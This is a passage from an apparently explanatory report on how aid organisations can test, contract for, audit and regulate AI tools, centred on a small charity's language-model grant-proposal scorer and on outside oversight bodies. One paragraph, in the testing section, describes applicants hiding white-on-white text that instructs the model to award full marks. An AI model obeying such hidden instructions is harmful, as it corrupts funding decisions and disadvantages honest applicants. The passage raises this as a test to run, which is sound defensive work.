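McElhinney and colleagues give grant proposal writing as an example of low-risk use, because an error in the text has few consequences, but an error in scoring could cause a village to lose its clinic. The scoring tool belongs in at least Tier 2 because its scores would determine which 30 proposals nobody reads, even though the manager might call them internal advice, which would put the tool in Tier 1. There is also a good case for Tier 3, since no person would oversee those 30 rejections, and under the framework organisations should pick the higher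 tier when in doubt.

The charity therefore adds two safeguards. In each round, staff will also read ten proposals chosen at random from the lower half, and any partner can ask for a person to read its proposal. With these safeguards, it settles on Tier 2. A strict reviewer could still object, because about 20 proposals would normally go unread.

### Trying the model on past proposals

The easiest test uses last round's 60 proposals, because the charity already knows what its readers thought of them. Staff first remove people's names and ask the partners for permission, because the partners submitted the proposals for a different purpose.

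Suppose the model's top 30 of 60 proposals include 12 of the 15 that won grants. Picking 30 at random would include seven or eight, so the scores contain useful information. But the other 30 proposals include three winners. If the charity read ten of those 30 at random, it would find one winner on average, so it would probably lose the other two without knowing it.

The readers may have been wrong, so two colleagues who took no part in the round could read the ten proposals on which the model and the readers disagreed most, without seeing either result. If these colleagues mostly agree with the model, the charity should look at how its own staff choose proposals. Judging a model only against past decisions would reward it for copying the committee's old preferences.

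Staff can run other checks without knowing statistics. They can submit the same proposals several times, because a language model may score identical text differently. If many proposals move in or out of the top 30, chance partly determines which ones make the cut. Staff can also rewrite ten proposals in more fluent English without changing the facts. If the scores rise by eight points on average, the model is rewarding good English, which would favour international organisations over local ones.

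The charity should test every language its partners write in. McElhinney and colleagues warn that performance can fall in less widely used languages in ways a supplier's own tests don't show. Staff should also check whether applicants can cheat, for example by adding white text on a white background that instructs the model to award full marks. A human reader wouldn't see the instruction, but the model might follow it.

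### Questions for the supplier, and the contract

The charity has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. It should ask then who made the underlying model, whether the supplier will store the proposals or train on them, and how the supplier tested the scoring. Good results on American research grants are weak evidence that the tool can score proposals for wells in Chad.

McElhinney and colleagues list eight minimum contract terms, including liability for errors that harm people. *SAFE AI Framework* reports that the current tools, in version 1.2, still cover audit rights, notice of model changes, data ownership and exit. Three of these would most help the charity find and fix mistakes.

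A right to audit lets the charity, or a reviewer it chooses, examine the system's records and test results during the contract and for some time afterwards. If a partner complains about a low score, staff need to know which version of the model produced it and what instructions it had.

A supplier can replace the model overnight, leaving the charity with one that was not tested in the trial. The contract could require 30 days' notice of model changes and let the charity keep the old version until the end of the round.

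Exit terms should require the supplier to return the charity's scores and settings in a usable format and to delete the proposals. A charity that can't get its records back may keep paying for a tool it distrusts.

McElhinney and colleagues advise organisations not to buy from a supplier that refuses the minimum terms. This is sound advice, but hard for a small charity to follow. A large technology company is unlikely to rewrite its standard contract for a customer with 40 employees. A smaller supplier may agree to every term but rent its model from that same company, and then it can't promise notice of changes it doesn't control. The framework suggests that organisations negotiate together.

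A charity on its own can still protect itself against unannounced changes by keeping ten old proposals and scoring them again before each round. If the scores have moved more than they did between repeated runs in the trial, something has probably changed.

The charity could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The model then stays the same until the charity changes it, and the proposals can stay on the charity's computers. However, there may be no supplier to call when something breaks, and the one person who looks after the laptops would have to maintain the model too.

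### Signing off and stopping

The grants manager runs the trial, so someone else should approve the tool. In a small charity this could be a board member or the finance committee. The approval should include the model's version, the trial results and the remaining risks, in words a partner could understand. The charity should also tell applicants that a model will score their proposals and explain how to ask for a human reader.

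The programme director, as the responsible owner, doesn't need to be a programmer. She does need the authority to stop the tool in the middle of a round, and a deputy who can do so when she is away. The charity agrees before launch to stop using the scores if:

- the ten old proposals' average score moves by more than five points out of 100;
- staff find three or more proposals worth funding among the ten they read from the lower half;
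- the supplier changes the model or its use of data without warning;
- the owner leaves and nobody has taken over before the next round.

The second condition is based on the trial, which found three winners in the lower half. If that number stays the same, a random ten will include all three only about 3% of the time, so finding three would be a strong sign that the model has become worse. But the check can easily miss a decline, because even if the number of good proposals in the lower half doubled to six, staff would find at least three in only about 31% of rounds. The owner should therefore add up the results over several rounds, and look sooner if a partner complains.

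McElhinney and colleagues allow for the tool to be paused, repaired by the supplier or withdrawn permanently, with a written reason in each case. While it is out of use, two people read every proposal, as before.

### Is it worth the work?

The time this procedure takes depends on the organisation, but a rough budget for the charity might be:

| Task | Staff hours |
|---|---|
| Inventory, tier and first impact assessment | 16 |
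| Trial on past proposals | 40 |
| Supplier questions and contract | 16 |
| Second impact assessment | 28 |
| Transparency Card and sign-off | 12 |
| **Total before launch** | **112** |
| Upkeep each year | 72 |

Upkeep takes 72 hours a year, with 40 spent reading the random proposals in two rounds and 32 on quarterly reviews. The tool saves 120 hours of reading a year, so the charity would be 64 hours worse off after the first year and 16 hours worse off after the second. It would break even in the third year and then save 48 hours a year, not counting the supplier's fees or time spent on complaints.

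The first impact assessment might have led to a better idea. Described without mentioning AI, the problem is that staff spend too long reading proposals. Suppose 15 of the 60 proposals in a round break a basic rule, for example by asking for more than the maximum grant, and staff currently read them in full. A ten-minute checklist for every proposal would take ten hours a round and save 30, for a net saving of 20 hours a round, or 40 a year. That is almost as much as the model saves in a good year, and the charity could explain each of these rejections in one sentence.

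The model saves time mainly by letting staff skip reading some proposals, and most of its risk comes from the proposals they skip. If staff read everything and used the scores only as a second opinion, the tool would be much safer but would save almost no time. A language model might be more useful to this charity for finding missing documents and budgets that don't add up. Staff can check each problem it flags in a minute, and a partner can correct the mistake before anyone judges its proposal.

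With 600 proposals a round, the tool would save ten times as much reading, while the contract and the two assessments would take about as long as before. Larger organisations can therefore justify tools that small ones can't, even when both follow the same procedure.

### Where to find expertise

The charity's trial needs only time and a spreadsheet, but a tool that scores households from phone records needs specialists. McElhinney and colleagues cite an industry estimate from May 2025 that one thorough outside review takes six weeks and costs £100,000 to £150,000. The charity could not justify that expense, because even at £50 an hour, the model saves only £6,000 worth of reading a year.

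Five charities using the same product could split the cost of a review, paying £20,000 to £30,000 each. Each would still have to test the product on its own proposals, since a model may work well on health proposals in English but badly on farming proposals in French. Two charities could also review each other's trials at almost no cost. Their staff would understand grants but might lack technical skills, and they may hesitate to criticise people who will soon be reviewing them. When money is short, McElhinney and colleagues consider it realistic to check a Tier 2 tool using the supplier's evidence, the organisation's own sample tests and a review by another agency or an academic.

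Universities can offer more technical skill. In Sierra Leone, researchers built and tested the medicine tool that the government now runs. Smaller projects can help an organisation write its rules. LSE (2026), for example, is a consultancy paper on AI use, written for ACCORD, a centre for asylum research. It is based partly on interviews with people at CARE International UK, UNDP and other organisations. But researchers move on when a project ends, so the organisation should agree at the start who will retest the tool afterwards.

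Donors could fund a shared service to review and test these tools. The UK Government Actuary's Department reviewed CERF's grant-size model, but most local charities have no access to such a reviewer. Coppi reports that the UN's computing centre now offers UN agencies a closed environment in which to test AI systems safely. A service like this would help small charities more if it were open to them and employed people who could interpret the results. It would also need some independence from the donor, which may hope the tool will cut costs.

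An organisation that can't get any of this help can refuse a tool it can't check. McElhinney and colleagues count a documented refusal as a success and ask for a note of what the organisation will do instead. Coppi thinks the least risky systems are those that aid organisations develop themselves, using open-source software and trusted providers, but he doubts that most could afford this soon. Refusing also has a drawback, because a good model might find eligible families whom a tired committee would miss, although an organisation can't know whether a model does this if nobody can test it.

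### Does the effort follow the risk?

McElhinney and colleagues say the tiers make the framework realistic for organisations with little money. This seems fair for the lowest tier. One or two days is a reasonable amount of time to spend deciding how staff may use a translation tool, and few organisations would need a specialist to do it.

The difficulty begins at Tier 2. The requirements scale "to risk, not to organisational capacity". This is right for families, since losing food aid hurts them as much whether a small charity or a UN agency made the mistake. But 112 hours is nearly three hours of work for each of the charity's 40 employees, and about 20 seconds for each employee of an agency with 20,000. The second impact assessment also calls for people who know about technology, programmes, data protection, community engagement, protection, safeguarding and law. At the charity, one person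 may cover three of these subjects, and there may be nobody who knows about technology.

Some requirements also fit small users badly. Version 1.1 recommends reviewing a language model's output every month, even in Tier 1, but the charity would use its scorer only twice a year. The companion guidance lists a yearly independent bias audit for Tier 2, which is hard to reconcile with its advice that a peer review may be enough when money is short. A small organisation would need to decide which to follow and record why.

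Organisations also choose their own tier, and a busy manager has a reason to choose the lowest. Calling the scorer "advisory" would cut the expected work from a week or two to a day or two. Someone outside the project should check the tier first. A partner organisation could do this in an hour, because it mainly needs to find out what happens to a proposal with a low score.

*The Governance Gap in Humanitarian AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve, 2026) argues that smaller organisations can't govern AI alone, and that without shared assurance an organisation's ability to use AI will depend on its funding. The charity's budget supports that argument. If donors want local organisations to use AI and check it properly, they will have to pay for the checking as well as the software.

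The evidence on how SAFE AI was developed is much better than the evidence on how well it works. Its developers consulted aid workers and technical experts, and held focus groups with 193 people in Kakuma refugee camp and the nearby Kalobeyei settlement in Kenya. These discussions could show what refugees wanted from the rules, but not whether the rules prevent mistakes. CDAC Network doesn't name any organisation that has taken a tool through the current version, and the May guidance left a library of case studies for a later phase. Version 1.1 also doesn't say which projects its typical times come from.

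A few completed Transparency Cards from small charities would help settle the question if they gave the hours staff spent, the errors staff found and whether the project went ahead. Cards from projects that stopped would be especially valuable, because other charities could avoid paying to discover the same problem.

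## Checks from outside: auditors, donors, regulators and courts

A Transparency Card contains what an organisation has found out about its own tool, so it is more convincing if someone with no stake in the tool has checked it. Reviewers, auditors, donors, regulators and courts could all do this, but few of them have both access to the tool and the power to make an organisation change it.

### Peer review of predictive models

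In 2019 OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data created a peer review process for predictive models. The sector had no common way to document such models or to judge whether they were sound and ready for use, according to the Centre's *How can my organization ensure responsible data practice*. The specialists who built the models could also overlook ethical problems.

The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *The Centre's Predictive Analytics Focus* explains that the first version of the review process had three steps and judged models on technical quality, ethics and relevance to humanitarian work. The later version has five steps: the developers submit the model, it goes through a technical review, the developers submit a plan for using it, an ethical review takes place, and a final report is issued. Asking for the plan separately makes sense because the same forecast can have very different uses.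 A forecast that 50,000 people will flee could help a charity stock tents or help a government close its border before they arrive.

The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Call for Reviewers* asks for independent experts, some in statistics or data science and others in practical ethics. The reviewers can inspect what the developers give them, but they can't make anyone submit a model or stop using one. In *A framework for the responsible use of predictive analytics*, Poirier describes the process as advisory support.

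The Centre for Humanitarian Data does not appear to publish a total of the models it has reviewed, but at least three reviews are public. By comparison, CERF had 25 frameworks for acting on forecasts in November 2025. The Centre's *Reviewing the Danish Refugee Council's Foresight Model* describes its review of a displacement forecast that the charity had used for Myanmar and later for the Sahel. The other two reviews covered the drought triggers described in OCHA's *Drought Anticipatory Action Trigger in Burkina Faso* (2022) and the Anticipatory Action Working Group, Niger's *Drought Anticipatory Action Trigger in Niger* (2023). The Niger trigger can release CERF money from six months before the rainy season.

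The Centre's own analysts built the model behind the trigger in Burkina Faso, so the Centre was reviewing its own work. Outside experts reduce this conflict of interest but don't remove it, since the Centre recruits them. Even so, such a review could have helped in Malawi, where an expert who knew the country's farms might have asked which variety of maize people were planting.

### What WFP's auditors covered

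Internal auditors can see records that peer reviewers can't, and they don't have to wait for a team to volunteer. WFP's internal auditors work in the office of its Inspector General, who reports to the agency's head and to the governments on its Executive Board. In 2025 they completed 19 audits of country operations that together accounted for $2.9 billion, or 38% of WFP's spending in the field. According to WFP's *Annual report of the Inspector General* (2026), the audits covered 8 of the 16 operations that the office had rated high-risk.

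Many other offices have gone a long time without an audit. The slides for WFP's *2025 Annual Report of the Inspector General* (2026) list 41 of 85 country offices as overdue for an audit, and 18 had not been audited for more than ten years. The average gap between audits has grown from 2 years to 3.1 for high-risk offices and from 10 years to 13.7 for low-risk ones. A proxy means test could go through several versions in that time without an auditor seeing any of them. The Inspector General's office had a budget of $19.9 million in 2024, which WFP plans to cut to $16.6 million by 2027.

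The auditors also examined targeting. They found better design and controls in Ethiopia and Yemen, but the offices in Zambia and Tajikistan lacked the analysis to support their choices of whom to help. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, long delays between selecting people and delivering aid made the selection less useful. Offices across the agency kept few records of the risk of including or excluding the wrong people. Where these records are missing, auditors can report the gap but can't tell from it how many families an office missed.

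In a separate audit of WFP's data systems, the auditors asked for privacy risk assessments of SCOPE, the platform that holds recipients' records, and for checks that each system had permission to operate. They also reviewed WFP's AI strategy in an advisory assignment, which gives no rating. The review compared WFP's rules and management with those of other organisations and found WFP roughly level with other UN bodies but behind private companies in formal governance.

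WFP's Inspector General can't order a country office to change a formula. Managers agree to actions in response to each finding, and they agreed to 389 in 2025. The Executive Director approves the audit plan, and in 2025 the Inspector General's office postponed one audit at managers' request, to avoid disrupting staff cuts. The Inspector General says the office is still sufficiently independent. It publishes most of its audit reports, so outsiders can at least see what it asked managers to do.

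### The UN audit of country pooled funds

The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) audits OCHA. Its 2025 *Audit of the management and oversight of country-based pooled funds* covers 2023 and 2024, when these funds allocated about $2.1 billion. The auditors judged the controls effective overall but found a serious gap in how some funds choose their partners.

A fund can hold an open call for proposals or, in an urgent case, invite a few organisations it has already chosen. The second method, called a reserve allocation, accounted for 56% of the money in 2024. In ten of the 15 reserve allocations the auditors examined, the fund had picked a single partner for each project. In five of those ten it had not recorded why, so an outsider can't tell whether a good score, a long working relationship or a personal favour decided the matter.

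OCHA accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations. It promised to monitor these choices more closely and to add a feature to its grant system to ensure that funds upload their allocation strategies. The audit did not reopen any of the five undocumented choices, and testing a scoring model was outside its scope.

### Checking the formula as well as the paperwork

No public audit appears to have tested a humanitarian allocation algorithm itself. The actuarial review of CERF's grant-size model comes closest, but the fund has published only the review's conclusion. The audits of WFP and the pooled funds examined the process around a tool, including who approved it, whether staff kept records and who could change the data.

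This difference matters because a bad formula can pass an audit of its paperwork. In the case of the family that lost its aid because of an old car with no fuel, an auditor would find that every control had worked. A committee had approved the nine points for a car, the registry listed the car correctly and the computer added up the score correctly.

To find the error, the auditor would need a new survey of households, including rejected ones. The auditor could also recalculate a few hundred scores from the original records to check whether the software uses the weights that managers approved. Governments have begun similar checks on their own systems. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies and found that six failed its basic requirements.

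Aid auditors could do the same with help from a statistician. WFP's Inspector General plans to use AI and data analysis more, and to audit more themes and fewer individual countries. A themed audit could test one targeting formula in several countries, which would suit an agency that uses similar methods in many places.

### What donors can require

A grant agreement usually lets a donor ask for accounts and recover misspent money. The donor can also add conditions and refuse the next grant if the charity ignores them. Donors therefore have more influence than auditors over a charity's choice of tools, at least before they sign the agreement.

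Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) requires grant winners to sign an Accountable Grant Agreement, as in its *Call for Proposals (CfP) Invitation and Statement of Outcomes*, a 2026 competition worth up to £7 million for protection work in Jordan. The paperwork for another FCDO competition, *Support for British nationals affected by forced marriage and FGM*, includes an AI disclosure form and a data sharing agreement. That programme isn't humanitarian aid, but the FCDO could attach a similar form to its aid grants and ask about any tool that affects who gets help.

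A donor's conditions are weaker when the money passes through several organisations. Suppose a donor pays a UN agency, which pays an international charity, which pays a local charity, which rents a scoring tool from a supplier. The donor's agreement says that outsiders may inspect any such tool, but it binds only the agency. The clause has to appear in three more contracts before the donor's inspectors can reach the supplier. If each organisation has an 80% chance of copying the clause into its contract, it reaches the supplier only about half the time.

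Donors also can't usually send their own auditors into a UN agency. Under the UN's single audit principle, only the UN's own auditors examine its accounts. One donor's terms are even harder to apply in a pooled fund, because the donors' money (from 45 donors in 2024) is mixed together and nobody can tell whose money paid for which project.

Pooled funds do have one advantage: OCHA could require all its partners to disclose their allocation tools by adding a standard clause to the grant agreements it signs with them. Its country and regional funds supported 1,103 projects in 2024. Donors sit on the group that advises OCHA on these funds, so they could ask for the clause there. The United States' list of 17 countries shows that a large donor can attach detailed conditions to pooled money.

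Danai Nhando, a human rights lawyer, wants donors to make AI governance a condition of funding and to include its cost in the grant. In *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis* (2026), she argues that funders now reward organisations for adopting AI but spend too little on overseeing it. Without that money, the condition would favour large organisations that already have lawyers and analysts.

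Britain's Humanitarian Diplomacy, Data and Deployment programme will give up to £11.9 million to one partnership for work from March 2027 to March 2029, with expressions of interest due by 11 December 2026. *Apply Now* (Vota, 2026) lists independent standards and assurance for ethical AI among the work the grant could support, along with practical testing. But the grant also has to cover diplomacy, access to people in need, protection and the rapid deployment of specialists. A tenth of the full amount would pay for about 8 to 12 outside reviews of AI tools over the two years, at £100,000 to £150,000 each.

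### What the EU AI Act covers

A regulator can compel an organisation to act whether or not it has signed an agreement. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets the strictest duties for uses it classes as high-risk. These uses include deciding whether people qualify for essential public benefits and services, when the system is used by a public authority or on its behalf. They also include recruitment, such as filtering applications or evaluating candidates.

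Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data and keep technical documents that regulators can demand. Organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them, and can face fines for breaking the rules. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on these uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, so an organisation should check which date now applies.

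The EU AI Act covers organisations established in the EU that use AI systems, even if the people affected live elsewhere. A Danish charity that uses AI to screen job applicants for its Nairobi office would therefore probably have to follow the recruitment rules. If it scores families in Chad for cash aid, its position is less clear. The benefits rule applies only to work by or for a public authority, and lawyers could argue over whether a charity spending a government grant abroad meets that test, and whether a simple regression, such as a proxy means test, counts as AI under the Act.

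The families may have no rights under the Act, even if the charity has duties under it. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems, but its stated scope includes affected people only if they are in the EU, so a rejected family in Chad probably couldn't ask for one.

Tools that rank countries or districts fall outside the benefits rule because they don't decide whether a particular person qualifies. The law therefore places stricter requirements on a program that screens 200 applicants for a nursing post than on an index that helps decide which countries share $150 million.

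### UN immunity and data protection

Under a 1946 treaty, national courts can't hear a case against the UN unless it waives its immunity, and authorities can't search its files. These protections are meant to stop a host government from using its courts to control the UN's work. Without them, a government that wanted aid to go only to its supporters might sue an agency for feeding other people.

The treaty also requires the UN to provide another way to settle private disputes, but this requirement can have little effect in practice. After UN peacekeepers introduced cholera to Haiti in 2010, victims asked the UN for compensation. In 2013 it refused to consider their claims, and in 2016 an American appeals court upheld its immunity. A family claiming that a formula scored it wrongly would have an even harder time.

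People who receive aid can't use the special tribunals where UN staff challenge decisions about their employment. They can appeal to the agency that left them out or report misconduct to its investigators, but the agency sets the rules for both procedures. A company that supplies a scoring tool to the UN has no immunity of its own, but a claimant would need to identify it and might need documents that the UN can withhold.

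UN agencies have their own data protection rules, including principles the UN adopted in 2018 and a WFP guide to protecting personal data. These require agencies to assess risks, keep data secure and collect only the data they need, but no outside regulator can enforce them. WFP's auditors found that country offices applied the rules unevenly, and that the agency had removed its regional data protection leads when it restructured in 2025.

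Charities based in the EU have to follow its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) even when they handle data about people elsewhere. It limits decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone, and in many such cases the person can ask for a human to reconsider. A Syrian refugee in Lebanon could in principle use this right against a Dutch charity. If WFP had used a formula to reject the same refugee, he could appeal only through WFP's own process.

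### The theft of data on 600,000 households in Gaza

On 14 May 2026, attackers broke into the system that people in Gaza use to register with WFP for food and cash. They took names, identification numbers, phone numbers and details of where people lived. A WFP spokesperson said about 600,000 households were affected, Antoniuk reported in *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients*.

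This was a data breach, not an allocation error, but it tested the same outside checks under easier conditions. WFP knew when the attack had happened and roughly whom it affected, whereas an agency may never learn that its formula has left a family out.

WFP shut down the Gaza enrollment system after the cyberattack and investigated. It also brought in outside experts, according to teiss' *UN food program reports cyberattack on Gaza enrollment system*. It told aid recipients through the messaging service Telegram on 31 May, 17 days after the attack. A family that had lost its phone or didn't use Telegram could easily have missed the message.

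The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh argued that a delay this long had left people unable to protect themselves. Its *The World Food Programme Must Ensure the Protection of the Palestinian Data* (2026) compares the delay with a common standard of 72 hours. EU law sets that deadline for telling the regulator, and the people affected must be told "without undue delay" if the risk to them is high. The comparison still reflects badly on WFP, which has no regulator to tell. 7amleh also cites reports that WFP staff had warned of the weakness, and that WFP had not assessed the risk to families by the day it told them.

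The table compares the family's position with what it would have been if a charity based in the EU had lost the data.

| | WFP | Charity based in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to hear about it | The people affected, under the UN's own rules | The regulator within 72 hours, and the people affected if the risk to them is high |
| Who can investigate | WFP, the UN's auditors and any experts they invite | A national regulator, which can demand records |
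| Who can impose a penalty | WFP's managers and governing bodies can discipline staff | The regulator can fine the charity |
| How a family can seek compensation | By asking WFP or the UN | By suing in court |

The checks in the right-hand column may work less well in practice than they appear to. A family in Gaza would need a lawyer in Europe and would have to show what harm the breach had caused. But a regulator could open a case without waiting for the family.

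7amleh asked WFP to commission an independent investigation that included Palestinian organisations and to report the findings to its Board and donors. *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* (Fatafta, Coppi and Khan, 2026) called on donors to demand independent security audits from the organisations they fund, first in Gaza and then in other dangerous conflicts, and to pay for those audits. This is probably the most practical route, since donors can decide what to ask for before the next grant, even though they can't put WFP on trial.

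Less than three weeks before the attack, the Inspector General's annual report described WFP's data protection as inconsistent. The report didn't mention the Gaza system, but the case shows how slowly an auditor's general warning can lead to repairs in any particular place.

### Independent assurance under SAFE AI

Assurance is evidence, checked against a set standard, that a system works and is run as claimed. Organisations now check themselves against the SAFE AI framework, but its second phase is meant to add independent assurance. Two UK officials wrote in the framework's foreword that this is "what will make it enforceable".

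McElhinney and colleagues compare independent assessment of AI systems with aircraft safety, where the people who certify a plane aren't the ones who built it. They want assessors to test AI systems for the ways they fail in humanitarian work, and organisations to meet transparency requirements before using a system. They also want people to have the right to know that a system influences decisions about them and how to challenge it. If people can't find this out or challenge the system, the assessor would have to report it.

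Researchers have started to design such assessments. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a chart of who is responsible at each stage, set interview questions for everyone involved, a scale for rating how well the organisation follows good practice, and a report modelled on accountants' reports. The researchers tried this method on two AI systems, one of which tags business documents. Interviews and ratings could reveal that nobody is responsible for a tool or that staff ignore complaints, but the assessor would also need survey data to find out how many eligible families a formula misses.

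Nobody has settled who would pay for outside reviews. If an organisation hires its own assessor, the assessor has a reason to be lenient to win the next contract. A donor that pays may also favour a lenient review if it hopes the tool will save it money. A small levy on all aid would weaken both incentives. One cent in every $100 of the $33.3 billion spent in 2025 would raise $3.3 million, enough for about 20 thorough reviews a year. But donors would have to agree to the levy, and a fund manager would have to collect it.

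Independence is also a problem for the framework's developers. The UK government, which funded SAFE AI, hosted its first public event, according to ReliefWeb's *FCDO SAFE AI Roundtable*. CDAC Network maintains the standard and helps organisations prepare for verification, according to its *Community of Practice*. If it also did the verifying, it would be assessing work it had helped prepare. Aid organisations have already solved a similar problem with the Core Humanitarian Standard, their common standard for good aid work. The CHS Alliance helps maintain it, and a separate body, HQAI, audits organisations against it.

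Donors are the most likely to make assurance binding, by refusing to fund high-risk tools that have not passed it. UN agencies' governing boards could also require it, which would avoid the problem of immunity because the rule would be internal. A standard that only Britain required would have little effect on an agency that gets most of its money elsewhere.

McElhinney and colleagues also think assurance would protect organisations when something goes wrong, because critics would ask "Did you follow the standard?" instead of "Why did you do this?" This may encourage cautious managers to take part, but it is a poor outcome for a family that has lost its food, because an organisation could follow every step and still use a formula that harms people. The certificate should help the family find out what happened, and the organisation should still have to explain why it acted as it did.

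### Paying for checks while aid is shrinking

Every dollar spent on reviewers is a dollar less for food, and this objection is stronger when budgets are falling. Whether a review is worth the money depends mostly on the size of the programme. Suppose an agency has $5 million for transfers of $100 each, and 60% of the transfers go to eligible households, so it reaches 30,000 of them. An outside review costs $150,000, which leaves 48,500 transfers. If the review helps the agency raise the share going to eligible households to about 62%, it reaches as many of them as before, and any further improvement is a gain.

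After paying for a review, a programme with $500,000 could fund only 3,500 transfers instead of 5,000. It would need to raise its accuracy from 60% to 86% to make up for the cost, and no review is likely to improve accuracy that much.

McElhinney and colleagues reply that parliaments and voters are already suspicious of how aid is spent, so an agency that can't explain its own tools may lose more money than a review would have cost. They have no figures to show this, and a review could also uncover a scandal that makes donors leave. The arithmetic is a better defence of assurance, but only for large programmes and for tools that many organisations share.

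A donor could require a full outside review only when a tool directs several million dollars a year, and pay for that review separately from the aid. For a small programme, the donor could fund a survey of 250 households for about $2,500 and ask someone from another organisation to choose the sample.
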